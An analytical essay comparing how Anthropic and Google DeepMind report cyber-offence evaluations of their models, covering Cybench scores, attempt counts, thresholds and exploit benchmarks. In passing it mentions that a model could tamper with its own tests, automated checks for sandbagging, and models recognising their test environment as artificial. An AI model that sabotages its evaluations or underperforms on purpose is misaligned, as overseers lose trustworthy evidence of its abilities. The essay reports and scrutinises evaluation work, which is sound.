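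The exclusions matter more for the averages charted in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, which cover only 30 of the 34 challenges Anthropic had run. Anthropic gives no reason for dropping the other four. If the model failed all four, leaving them out would raise an average of 40% to about 45%.

#### One attempt, ten attempts

Anthropic's best-known Cybench comparison is in its post on cyber defence. With ten attempts at each challenge, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved 35.9%. According to the chart caption, both figures appear to be for the same 37 challenges, though neither corresponds to a whole number of them. That is normal if Anthropic ran more than ten attempts per challenge and averaged over possible groups of ten, as in the pass@k formula.

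The post shows the single-attempt (pass@1) results only as bars in the chart. The Opus 4.5 card gives 60% for Sonnet 4.5, on a set that Anthropic describes as 39 challenges rather than 37. The text of these documents gives no figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its pass@10 result implies a pass@1 between 3.6% and 35.9%, because a model's pass@10 can't be lower than its pass@1 or more than ten times as high.

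Anthropic says its models' success rate doubled in six months. The rate did double from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 when each had ten attempts, although the models came out seven months apart. With one attempt, Sonnet 4.5's rate is at least 1.7 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, if the small difference between the challenge sets doesn't matter, and it could be several times as high. So reporting ten attempts doesn't necessarily exaggerate the progress, but it does make both models look stronger than one attempt would, which suits the post's argument that determined attackers and defenders will try many times.

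Sonnet 4.5's score rises to 76.5% with ten attempts at each challenge and to just over 80% with 30. If it had a 60% chance of solving each challenge on every attempt, ten attempts would be enough to solve nearly all of them. It must therefore solve many of the challenges almost every time and fail nearly a fifth of them even after 30 attempts. More attempts of the same kind would add little, and solving the rest would probably require a longer attempt, a better harness or a better model.

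#### Opus 4.5's second score

Opus 4.5 has two published scores at one attempt. Its system card gives 82%, and Hugo Bowne's online summary of Anthropic's later results gives 89% on a set of 35 challenges. The summary also lists newer Claude models that had reached 100%.

The smaller set alone could explain the rise. An average of 82% over 39 challenges is about 32 solves, and 89% over 35 is about 31. Dropping four challenges that Opus 4.5 solved only about a fifth of the time would raise its score from 82% to 89% without any change in the model.

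This works only if the first score covers 39 challenges. If it covers 37, an average of 82% adds up to about 30 solves, and removing challenges can't raise that to 31, so Anthropic must have run the model again or changed something else. How to interpret the difference therefore depends on the number of challenges in the Opus 4.5 card, and that number may be left over from May. A list of the challenges Anthropic ran, with a success rate for each, would resolve this. Since Cybench is public, the list would reveal nothing about the private tests.

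### Testing without a formal threshold

Anthropic set a pass mark for cyber in the Claude 3 card, but its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer had one by Claude 4. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic says that cyber instead needs "ongoing assessment", and it uses the policy's safety levels, ASL-3 and ASL-4, as informal labels for two kinds of threat. Anthropic dropped these labels for Opus 4.5.

In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic also explains why it has not committed to a cyber threshold. The policy is about catastrophes, which Anthropic defines as single incidents that cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. No cyberattack has yet reached that scale, and the company is uncertain whether one could. It adds that this may change as models become more autonomous, and cites a partly AI-automated espionage campaign that it had recently disrupted.

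The lack of a threshold doesn't seem to have reduced the amount Anthropic publishes on cyber. The cyber section for Claude 4 runs to about seven pages and the one for Sonnet 4.5 to about fourteen, although the policy didn't require a comprehensive assessment of Sonnet 4.5 because it was not "notably more capable" than earlier models. Anthropic says it wrote the longer section because it is interested in models that help defenders. Smaller releases got much less space, with about two pages for Claude Opus 4.1 and part of a page for Claude Haiku 4.5. The Haiku card is almost as brief on biological weapons and autonomy, where the policy does set thresholds, so the size of the release is a likelier cause of the brevity than the lack of a cyber threshold.

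For one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic had set 0.6 as the score below which it could rule out a dangerous level of ability, and it reports that Opus 4.5 narrowly passed this threshold with 0.604. The cyber section of the Opus 4.5 system card has no such threshold. Anthropic concludes there that the model does not show "catastrophically risky capabilities", but readers can't tell which results would have led to the opposite conclusion. A fixed threshold would also have given Anthropic a reason to keep the challenges and the metric the same, or to explain how changing either affected the threshold.

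However, a threshold doesn't guarantee this, as OpenAI's change of CTF set in 2025 shows. Anthropic used its rule for Claude 3.7 Sonnet only to decide whether to run harder tests, but the rule was more informative than either approach because readers could check it against the published results.

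## Anthropic's vulnerability and exploit tests in its 2026 cards

Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 that all its current cyber tests, including Cybench, were saturated and that it could no longer use them to track progress. It kept its old list of CTF categories in the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but switched in April to tests in which the model finds or exploits flaws in real software.

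| Card (2026) | Tests Anthropic names |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Private CTF challenges, Cybench, CyberGym |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Cybench, CyberGym, Firefox 147 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, June | ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, CyberGym, Firefox 147 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, June | ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, CyberGym, Firefox 147 |
| Claude Opus 5, July | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, CyScenarioBench |
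| Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, September | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147, among others |

Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The partners use it to secure their own software.

### Two scores of 100% on Cybench

Accounts of Opus 4.6's last Cybench results differ. The website AI World reports that the model reached about 100% at pass@30, which allows 30 attempts per task, and that Mythos Preview then did so on the first attempt (pass@1). Section 3 of Hugo Bowne's online summary of the Mythos Preview card lists a perfect pass@1 score for both models.

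Anthropic's February and April cards give different single-attempt scores for Opus 4.6. In February, Anthropic reported that the model solved 100% of the challenges when it had 30 attempts at each (pass@30) and averaged 93% with one attempt (pass@1). It had run 37 of the 40 challenges. In April, Anthropic published new pass@1 scores for Opus 4.6 and two other models on 35 challenges, and Opus 4.6 scored about 100%. Anthropic explained in a chart caption that it had corrected grading errors, which had marked some successful submissions as wrong.

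The smaller set of challenges can't account for the whole rise. An average of 0.93 over 37 challenges is about 34.4 solves, and a perfect score on 35 challenges is 35 solves. If all 35 were among the earlier 37, the model would have fallen short of a perfect score on them even if it had failed both dropped challenges every time. The same reasoning applies to Opus 4.5, which Anthropic put at 79% in the Opus 4.6 card and 89% in the Mythos Preview chart.

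In February, quoting Opus 4.6's score without the pass@30 label would have implied a reliability that Anthropic had not measured. AI World keeps the label but doesn't include the correction, so it describes a leap between the two models that the Cybench results don't show.

The changelog in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card lists a cut of 0.1 percentage points to a score on a general-knowledge exam. The log runs to 6 March and has no entry for Cybench, where the score changed by about seven points. Anthropic also disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested the model. It considered this a risk in principle, because a misaligned model could tamper with its own tests, but found no sign of tampering. The grading errors show that ordinary bugs can also change a score substantially.

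Mythos Preview had 10 attempts at each challenge, while the older models had 30. The smaller number of attempts hardly matters, because Mythos Preview succeeded in all 350, so its average failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

#### The private challenges

Cybench was only one part of the February test. Anthropic's challenge counts differ between the text and the chart captions, as they did in the Opus 4.5 card. They add up to 58 in the text and 49 in the captions. According to the captions, Opus 4.6 solved 45 of the 49 challenges, missing two in cryptography and two in binary exploitation.

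Those totals include Cybench. Since the model solved every Cybench challenge within 30 attempts, all four failures must have been on private challenges. There were at least 12 of these, so the model may have failed as many as a third of them, and "saturated" is a strong word for this part of the test. In April, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had surpassed all earlier models across its internal suite, but no longer published scores on the private CTF challenges.

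### CyberGym

CyberGym, which Anthropic had already used for Sonnet 4.5, has 1,507 tasks. In each one, the model must reproduce a known vulnerability from a general description of it. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *CyberGym Benchmark*, the tasks come from 188 projects, and the model succeeds if it produces an input that crashes the unpatched version of the program.

Anthropic gives the model one attempt at each task and reports the share solved. Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, compared with 51.0% for Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview scored 83%. Because there are so many tasks, chance affects the score much less than on Cybench. The standard 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's score is about plus or minus 2.4 percentage points.

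The number of attempts also affects these scores. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 reached 66.7% with 30 attempts and no cost limit, almost exactly what Opus 4.6 scored with one attempt. When also limited to one attempt, Sonnet 4.5 scored only 29.8%, according to the Opus 4.6 card.

Anthropic stated the budget per attempt on CyberGym for Sonnet 4.5, but not for Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. For those two it gives only the model's settings, which were no extended thinking, default effort and a separate tool for reasoning between steps. Sonnet 4.5's score barely changed from 28.9% in 2025, so the budget was probably similar, but readers have to infer this. Anthropic could have reported the budget as it did for a web-search benchmark in the Opus 4.6 card, where it states a limit of ten million tokens and charts how accuracy rises with the limit.

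Anthropic used CyberGym as a replacement only briefly. Mythos 5 scored 83.8% on it, according to Neowin, less than a point above Mythos Preview. Anthropic still listed the benchmark in the Sonnet 5 card at the end of June, but did not include it among the five tests it reported for Opus 5 in July.

### The two easiest flaws in Firefox

A crash shows that a flaw exists, but an attacker usually needs to turn the flaw into control over the program. Anthropic built its Firefox 147 test to measure whether a model can do this. Opus 4.6 had found several flaws in that version of the browser, which Mozilla fixed in the next one. In the test, a model receives 50 groups of crashes from that work and must develop an exploit for the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs without the process sandbox and other defences that surround it in the real product.

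Anthropic ran five trials from each group, 250 in all. It awarded 1 point for full code execution, 0.5 for partial control and 0 for no progress.

These trials are far from independent, because a model that starts from one group may move to any of the others, and almost all of Mythos Preview's successful runs relied on the same two flaws. Anthropic noticed this and repeated the test without those flaws. *Firefox 147*, another page of Bowne's summary, reports that Mythos Preview then achieved at least partial control in 85.2% of trials but full code execution in only 4.4%. With the two flaws included, it had achieved at least partial control in 84%. A reader who saw only the 84% and 85.2% figures would conclude that removing the flaws made no difference.

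The original version is a reasonable test because picking the weakest target is a skill and an attacker needs only one working exploit. But its percentage doesn't measure the share of flaws that the model can exploit. Anthropic's count of distinct flaws exploited is more useful for that. Mythos Preview exploited four, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably.

Oddly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better in the second version, without the two easiest flaws. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that the model had recognised these flaws as promising, failed to exploit them, and explored the others more thoroughly once they were gone.

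### ExploitBench

Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench. In a first-person account of the benchmark's origins, Bugcrowd argues that existing benchmarks do not clearly distinguish a crash from a full exploit, although defenders should react differently to each.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran the benchmark on its models. Each of the 41 tasks concerns a repaired flaw in Chrome's V8 engine. The benchmark breaks an exploit into 16 capabilities in five tiers, with full code execution at the top. Programs check every capability, without a human or a language model as judge. For the lower tiers, they compare the vulnerable engine with the repaired one. For the higher tiers, they repeat the exploit with the memory arranged differently each time,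 so a value that worked once by luck will fail. A separate scan of the transcripts checks for other kinds of cheating.

All models use the same harness and have 300 turns. There are two variants:

- Baseline, in which the harness adds no prompts about the budget
- Nudged, in which it warns the model to finish when the limit is near and encourages it to continue if it stops early

Each model gets three trials per flaw in each variant. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, then gave all the results and transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them. None of Anthropic's CTF results in 2025 had a check like this. The authors could look for flags found by luck, broken tools and scoring errors, but they could not have seen runs that Anthropic chose not to send.

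Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws in the two variants combined, counting the best of six attempts per flaw. The public leaderboard also gives the average number of capabilities over all trials, which shows how far a typical attempt gets.

No other model achieved full code execution in either variant. Each failed all 246 attempts, which puts its average success rate below about 1.2%. The harness may be part of the reason, because one other model on the leaderboard did reach this level on two flaws, but only with its developer's proprietary harness. A common harness makes the comparison between models fair but doesn't show the most that each one can do.

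GPT-6 Astra's 100% is not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 21 out of 41, because OpenAI gave Astra five runs per flaw and changed the scoring.

#### ExploitGym and SCONE-bench

Cheng and colleagues report two more benchmarks in the same post. One of them, ExploitGym, uses 898 patched vulnerabilities in open-source projects, V8 and the Linux kernel. OpenAI gives the number as 869 in its cards, so the two companies' percentages may be based on different sets of vulnerabilities.

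ExploitGym differs from ExploitBench in its limits and its harness. Each model has two hours and works in the harness its developer recommends, which is Claude Code for Anthropic's models. The time limit favours models that produce text quickly, so the same model could score higher on faster servers. The main results come from runs with some of the targets' security defences switched off.

The gap between the models depends on the scoring rule. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags in total and Opus 4.6 captured 36, a ratio of about six to one. Mythos Preview captured 157 of its flags through the intended flaw and Opus 4.6 captured 15 that way, a ratio of more than ten to one. Cheng and colleagues publish both counts.

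In SCONE-bench, models try to steal funds from smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, in a local simulation. The test uses 12 exploits that became public after the models' training data ends, which rules out memorised answers. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next model, counting the best of eight attempts at each contract. Because the score is a sum of money, a few contracts with large balances determine most of it. The researchers attribute the gap largely to Mythos Preview being the only model to exploit all 12, so the gap may depend on one or two contracts. They published the harness and the data, so others can rerun the test.

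### Which model had its safeguards on

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is generally available, and its classifiers detect cyber requests and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 is available to vetted partners without this rerouting. Anthropic says in the card that it tests whichever configuration suits the question and labels each result with the configuration used. It says Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

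This is a clear way to report ability and risk separately, but people who repeat the results sometimes drop the labels. *Claude Fable 5*, an article by the training company Data Science Dojo, credits Fable 5 with finding and exploiting flaws in 88.4% of attempts. MindFort, a security company, gives the same figure for Mythos 5 and identifies it as the rate of full exploits on Firefox 147. The article thus attributes the restricted model's result to the public one. It also presents the result as a general ability to attack software, although the test used crashes that another model had already found, in an engine without its usual defences.

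MindFort also compares Mythos 5 with Opus 5:

| Measure | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, flaws found | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets fully exploited | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, average capabilities per trial | 10.14 | 10.80 |

The models score almost the same on the first measure but differ more than threefold on the second. ExploitBench's average shows little difference, partly because models get credit for each capability on the way to an exploit, so two models can have similar averages even if one finishes far more exploits.

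In this table, OSS-Fuzz is Anthropic's own test, which SecurityWeek describes as measuring how well a model finds and then exploits flaws with little human steering. OSS-Fuzz is also the name of the Google collection of flaws that CyberGym is built on and that ExploitGym takes some of its tasks from. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents Opus 5's weakness at exploitation as deliberate, because the company avoided training the model on offensive cyber tasks.

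*Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic also gave results for Opus 5 at two-hour and six-hour budgets. Comparing the two results shows whether the model was still improving when the shorter test stopped. The new CyScenarioBench tests multi-stage operations, which the exploit benchmarks leave out.

Model versions can cause as much confusion as safeguards. The outside testers whose results appear in the Mythos Preview card had an early snapshot. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separates that snapshot from the April version because people had confused the two when comparing Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic writes that it generally reports results from the released model, but that many of its dangerous-capability tests use whichever snapshot scored highest. Anthropic doesn't say in the cyber section which applies there.

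### Judgement and discoveries in place of scores

Anthropic now explains more precisely than in 2025 what counts as success, and it distinguishes a crash, partial control and a full exploit. But the Mythos Preview card omits the list of tools and the statement on refusals that Anthropic included for Opus 4.6. Its cyber section takes up about seven pages, half as many as Sonnet 4.5's. The turn limit and the outside check on ExploitBench appear in the May post, which readers of the April card have to find separately.

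Anthropic also relies more on experts' impressions. It writes that internal testing of Opus 4.6 revealed abilities its benchmarks didn't capture, including some it had expected only later. It also says the model failed many of the hardest tasks, but doesn't describe the tasks or count the failures. Anthropic still cites this testing as part of its reason for introducing new safeguards. Acting on such impressions is sensible when benchmarks no longer capture a model's abilities, but outsiders can't check the impressions.

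For Mythos Preview's findings in real software, Anthropic refers readers to a companion post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The model found flaws that the software's developers didn't know about and turned many of them into working exploits. AI World reports that it found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

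Finding a previously unknown flaw is better evidence of skill than solving a benchmark task in one way, because there was no published answer for the model to reproduce. It also shows that the ability matters outside a test. But a list of discoveries isn't enough to judge how easily an attacker could repeat them. For that, a reader would also need to know how many programs the model searched, how long it ran, what that cost and how often it found nothing.

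Anthropic has published this kind of figure before. When it reported its work with Mozilla, it said Opus 4.6 had exploited the Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts.

Testing against real software also makes isolating the model more important. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because of incidents during cyber evaluations.

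## Google DeepMind's Gemini reports

Google DeepMind mostly reports its cyber results as counts, such as 11 of 12 challenges solved, so readers can see how much a single challenge affects the score. It has been less consistent about reporting test conditions. Its May 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro does not give the number of attempts for the cyber tests, but its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro gives that number for each model, along with the tools and most of the step limits, and warns that the models' scores are not strictly comparable.

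### The older challenges, from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2024 Google tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on the CTF suite from the paper by Phuong and colleagues. The suite has three sets. InterCode-CTF is at the level of a college student, the 13 challenges Google wrote are at the level of a graduate student, and the 13 from Hack the Box, a training site for hackers, are at the level of an experienced professional.

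Google later reran 1.5 Pro on the suite and plotted both sets of results in the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). The model did much better the second time, which Google thinks was probably due to further training and improvements to the harness. Google doesn't separate the two effects, but the results show that a model's score can change a lot without a new model generation.

Google also explains why the number of InterCode challenges fell from 81 to 76 between the two reports. It removed five that need internet access, which it doesn't allow in these tests for security reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75 of the remaining 76, or 99%. These details let readers calculate that the score would have been 93% if Google had kept the five and counted them as failures.

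Google has released the 13 challenges it wrote, so outsiders can repeat part of the test using Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software. They can't do this with Anthropic's private challenges. The drawback of Google's release is that later models may have seen the challenges in training.

#### Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "Experimental" model on 25 March 2025 and as a "Preview" version on 6 May. The model card, as updated on 9 May, covers both. In it, Google says that it publishes a detailed technical report once per model family, and that the next one would come after the 2.5 series became generally available. The version updated on 27 June, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Model Card* (2025), refers readers to that technical report for more detail.

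Under this schedule, people could use the model for weeks before the detailed report was due. Waiting for general availability makes more sense for a paper on a model's design, which may still change, than for safety tests, because an attacker can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one. The card partly makes up for the delay by giving the main cyber results for each version.

| Test | March version | May version |
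|---|---|---|
| Older suite, easy | 75 of 76 | Not reported |
| Older suite, medium | 10 of 13 | Not reported |
| Older suite, hard | 1 of 13 | Not reported |
| New benchmark, easy | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| New benchmark, medium | 11 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| New benchmark, hard | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Google labels each result with its version, which avoids the confusion over checkpoints in several OpenAI and Anthropic cards and gives readers a sense of how much the scores vary. The May version solved two more medium challenges than the March version and one fewer easy challenge, for a total of 22 compared with 21. Google says the two perform about equally well, which is fair given such a small difference.

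The new benchmark has 50 challenges according to the text, but the results cover only 48. The missing two must be easy or medium, because Google later confirmed that 12 of the 50 are hard. The difference can't affect the scores much, but Google doesn't explain it, just as Anthropic doesn't explain its Cybench exclusions.

A bigger omission from the May card is the number of attempts per challenge. Google writes that Gemini 2.5 Pro was significantly more capable on the medium and hard challenges. It states in its November report that it ran 10 to 30 attempts per challenge for the Gemini 2.0 models and 100 for 2.5 Pro. If the May charts used the same numbers, the newer model had a large advantage. At a 2% success rate per attempt, the chance of solving a challenge rises from 18% with 10 attempts to 87% with 100. Some of the reported increase could therefore have come from the extra attempts.

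Outside reviewers seem to have given little weight to such omissions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared developers' tests in July 2025. Its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits Google with a "high level of detail" on cyber, as well as AI baselines and an open-source suite. Anthropic's Claude 4 card received the same rating for detail, although it stated how many attempts each model got and Google's May card did not.

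### The "key skills" benchmark

Google had good reason to add a second benchmark that tests how much work a model saves an attacker. A low score on the older CTFs helps to rule out full automation, because a model that fails them can't carry out a whole attack on its own. But such a model might still save a human attacker a lot of work in parts of an attack that the CTFs leave out.

The new benchmark applies a framework that Rodriguez and colleagues at Google published in 2025. Google used threat intelligence and expert advice to choose a representative set of real attacks, and then worked out which skills an attacker would need for them. It settled on four:

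- reconnaissance, or finding information about a target and putting it to use
- tool development, or writing software for an attack
- tool use, or getting routine work done with existing software
- operational security, or staying hidden during and after the attack

Google then matched 50 challenges from an outside company to these skills. The fourth skill is unusual because it involves disguising an attacker's behaviour, which OpenAI lists among the things its own CTFs leave out.

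Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains the cost model behind the test. Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and worms. It divided each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions. One or two experts per attack estimated the cost of each phase, and Google estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

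Coverage matters in this cost model because the cost of an attack is spread across several phases. If finding and exploiting a weakness accounts for 40% of the cost, an AI that did all of this for free would still leave the attacker with the other 60%. In the May card, Google set its critical level at a cost reduction "of an order of magnitude or more", which means at least 90%. An AI could achieve that only by helping in nearly every expensive phase, so a high score on one skill would be weak evidence that it had reached the threshold.

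Given this reasoning, results for each of the four skills would be most useful, but Google breaks down its November results only by difficulty. So readers can't tell whether a model that solves most of the challenges is good at all four skills or fails whenever it has to avoid detection.

Google doesn't publish its cost estimates either. It says the challenges are meant to indicate how much a model would reduce an attacker's costs on average. For Gemini 3 Pro, it reports the number of challenges solved and its verdict, but not the cost reduction that connects them.

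Google counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, so one success in 75 attempts earns the same score as 75 successes. A success rate for each challenge would help readers estimate how much computing an attacker needs per success and how likely the attacker is to be detected.

#### A threshold without a number

Google DeepMind changed the critical level between the two documents. It published version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025 and version 3.0 in September. The May card defines the level by the tenfold cost reduction, measured against the AI tools of 2024. Under version 3.0, a model reaches the level if it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

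The new definition is closer to what people care about, because a smaller saving on a common attack might do more harm than a tenfold saving on an attack that nobody wants to carry out. But outsiders could have compared the number in the old definition with a published cost estimate. The new definition leaves more to the judgement of Google's experts, so it is more important that Google reports the evidence they had.

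Google also sets an alert threshold well below the critical level, so that if a model stays under it, no model developed before the next round of tests should reach the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the cyber alert threshold by solving 4 of the 12 hard challenges. Google doesn't say what score triggers the alert, so readers can't tell how far the model was from the critical level.

### Gemini 3 Pro

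The November 2025 report is Google's clearest account of how it runs its cyber tests. By then Google had retired the older CTF suite, which it said added little to the key skills benchmark. It ran Gemini 3 Pro on the original challenges, which it now calls v1, and on 13 new, harder ones, called v2. The table compares what Google states about its cyber tests in the two documents.

| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro card, May 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro report, November 2025 |
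|---|---|---|
| Task set and exclusions | Older suite and 48 of 50 new challenges; five exclusions explained | 12 hard challenges of the 50, and 13 new ones |
| Harness | No description; refers to Phuong and colleagues for the older suite | Described in an appendix |
| Tool list | None | Given by operating system, with additions for Gemini 3 Pro |
| Internet access | Not allowed | Web search |
| Step limit and token budget | None given | 40 steps for other models, no figure for Gemini 3 Pro, no token budget |
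| Number of attempts | None given | 10 to 200, by model |
| Scoring rule | Solved or not, without the number of attempts | One success in any attempt |
| Checkpoint | March and May versions, labelled | Final version |
| Refusals removed or not | No detail | No detail |
| Uncertainty | No detail | No detail |

The harness is a custom controller that runs the exchange between the model and its tools. At each step, it prompts the model to summarize what it has observed and check its strategy before choosing a single tool. If the model's output is badly formed, with a misplaced bracket for example, the controller returns the error and lets the model retry up to five times before the step fails. These retries are separate from attempts at the challenge, and they make the score depend less on how well the model formats its output.

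On Windows challenges, the model gets PowerShell, Microsoft's command line. On Linux, it gets Bash and Python. Google also gave Gemini 3 Pro three tools that earlier models didn't have: Python on Windows, a tool for reading long files on Linux, and web search on both.

Google also states how many attempts each model had. The last column shows how that number affects results on a hard challenge that a model solves 2% of the time.

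| Model | Attempts at each challenge | Chance of solving it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Pro | 10 to 30 | 18% to 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 50 on hard tasks, 32 to 46 on others | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | 78% |

Google says it raised the number of attempts for newer models to get a better signal on tasks that they rarely solve. That is sensible for a warning system, but it means the results chart compares models that had very different chances of succeeding by luck.

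#### From 6 to 11 of 12

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard v1 challenges, which Google describes as nearly double the 6 solved by what it calls "Gemini 2.5 models". But Google says in the appendix that Gemini 3 Pro benefited from "increased attempt budgets, longer step limits, and enhanced tool affordances" and that the results don't allow a strict comparison between models.

The first item in that list doesn't fit Google's own numbers. Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts, compared with 100 for 2.5 Pro and 200 for 2.5 Flash. Only Deep Think and the 2.0 models had fewer. Having fewer attempts than 2.5 Pro put Gemini 3 Pro at a slight disadvantage, so the number of attempts can't explain the rise from 2.5 Pro.

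Gemini 3 Pro may have benefited from a higher step limit. Google states that attempts ran for 40 steps "on all other models", which presumably means all except Gemini 3 Pro, and it gives no limit for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 attempts of 40 steps, or up to 4,000 steps per challenge. Gemini 3 Pro had only 75 attempts, but its total would have been larger if each attempt could run for more than about 53 steps. A limit of 100 steps, for example, would have given it 7,500. Longer attempts would also have allowed solutions that need more than 40 commands.

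The extra tools could have had a similar effect. One skill v1 tests is writing an exploit for a known flaw, and a model with web search can look up how that flaw works. Earlier models had to rely on what they had learned in training. If two or three of the hard challenges depended on such details, web search could account for much of the improvement. Google doesn't report whether it blocked any sites or how often Gemini 3 Pro used the search tool in its successful attempts.

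It is also unclear which model earned the earlier score of 6 cited in the November text. In May, both versions of 2.5 Pro had solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges. The 6 could come from a later version of 2.5 Pro, another model in the family, or a new run with more attempts. If it came from Deep Think, which had only 50 attempts at the hard tasks, Gemini 3 Pro's 75 attempts would have given it a slight advantage.

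On two of the 11 challenges it solved, Gemini 3 Pro found an easier route than the designers intended. Google's experts read the transcripts and concluded that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved both as intended. Google therefore counted them "on the side of caution". That is the right way to err in a test for danger, and because Google reports the decision, readers can use the stricter score of 9 out of 12. Google doesn't say whether it also checked the six earlier successes for shortcuts.

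The stricter count makes the rise less certain. Suppose Gemini 3 Pro solved the same six challenges as the earlier model and five more. If the models were equally able and differed on those five only by luck, the chance that all five would favour Gemini 3 Pro would be 1 in 32. If both shortcuts were among the five, the stricter count would leave only three differences, and the chance that all three would favour Gemini 3 Pro would be 1 in 8.

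Gemini 3 Pro is probably better at these challenges, since it solved more of them with fewer attempts than 2.5 Pro. But the test shows only that Gemini 3 Pro with more steps and better tools beats the earlier models without them. Google could have measured how much the model itself contributed by running Gemini 3 Pro with the old tools and 40 steps on just the 12 hard challenges. It had already plotted two results for one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

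Google argues that measuring its newest model accurately matters more than keeping the test the same, because older models are further from the critical level. That is a good argument when deciding whether to release Gemini 3 Pro, since an outdated limit would have hidden some of the model's ability. But Google also uses the results to describe progress, which requires comparing models under the same conditions. Its chart caption says Gemini 3 Pro shows "significantly stronger capabilities than Gemini 2.5 models", but the warning about comparability appears 13 pages later.

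#### None of the thirteen

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, which put it above the alert threshold. Google still concluded that the model was below the critical level, largely because it solved none of the 13 challenges in v2.

Each v2 challenge simulates a complete multi-stage attack. The model might have to explore a network, exploit a flaw, look around from its new position and then exploit a second flaw. Unlike v1, the set covers all seven attack patterns that Rodriguez and colleagues identified. v2 is a more realistic test than v1. Google says it developed v2 because it expected v1 to become inadequate soon.

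Google's description of v1 changed as well. In May it said that 2.5 Pro still struggled with most of the hard challenges, "which are representative of real-world scenarios", and gave this as one reason the model was below the critical level. In November, after a model had solved nearly all of them, Google described v1 as testing individual bottleneck tasks. Both descriptions can be true, because a challenge can be as hard as a real task without amounting to a whole attack. But a reader in May could reasonably have expected that a model scoring 11 out of 12 would have reached the critical level.

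The v2 test therefore matters most, although it is the least documented. Google calls the v2 results preliminary, leaves them out of the chart and says it hopes to publish more later. It reports 75 attempts per challenge for Gemini 3 Pro but doesn't say whether this includes v2. If it does, 75 failures on one challenge are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%, and 975 failures across all 13 challenges would put the average success rate below about 0.3%. These limits are reassuring if the set-up worked, but zero successes would mean little with only ten attempts per challenge.

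Google also says only that the model solved none of the challenges "end-to-end". A model that completed three of four stages every time would get the same zero as one that never got past the first. OpenAI reported rough milestones for its first cyber range. Similar figures from Google would have shown whether the next Gemini model was likely to need a small or large improvement to solve a challenge end-to-end, which matters because Google's alert system depends on predicting what the next model can do.

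Refusals are another possible source of false zeros. Google describes training and filters that stop Gemini 3 Pro from helping with attacks, but it doesn't say whether it removed them for the cyber tests. The 11 successes show that refusals did not block most of v1, but the model may have been more likely to refuse to carry out a complete simulated attack.

Google did check for other kinds of false failure. In May it looked at one attempt from each of the older CTF environments, choosing a successful one where possible. In November it sampled transcripts by hand and used Gemini to look for 12 kinds of problem, including faulty tool calls and errors in the test environment. It also searched automatically for sandbagging, in which a model does badly on purpose to avoid seeming dangerous, and found none. It reports reading transcripts by hand for sandbagging only in its AI research and misalignment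 tests, not in its cyber tests. In several of those transcripts, the model identified its surroundings as artificial. Google doesn't say how many faulty attempts its checks found.

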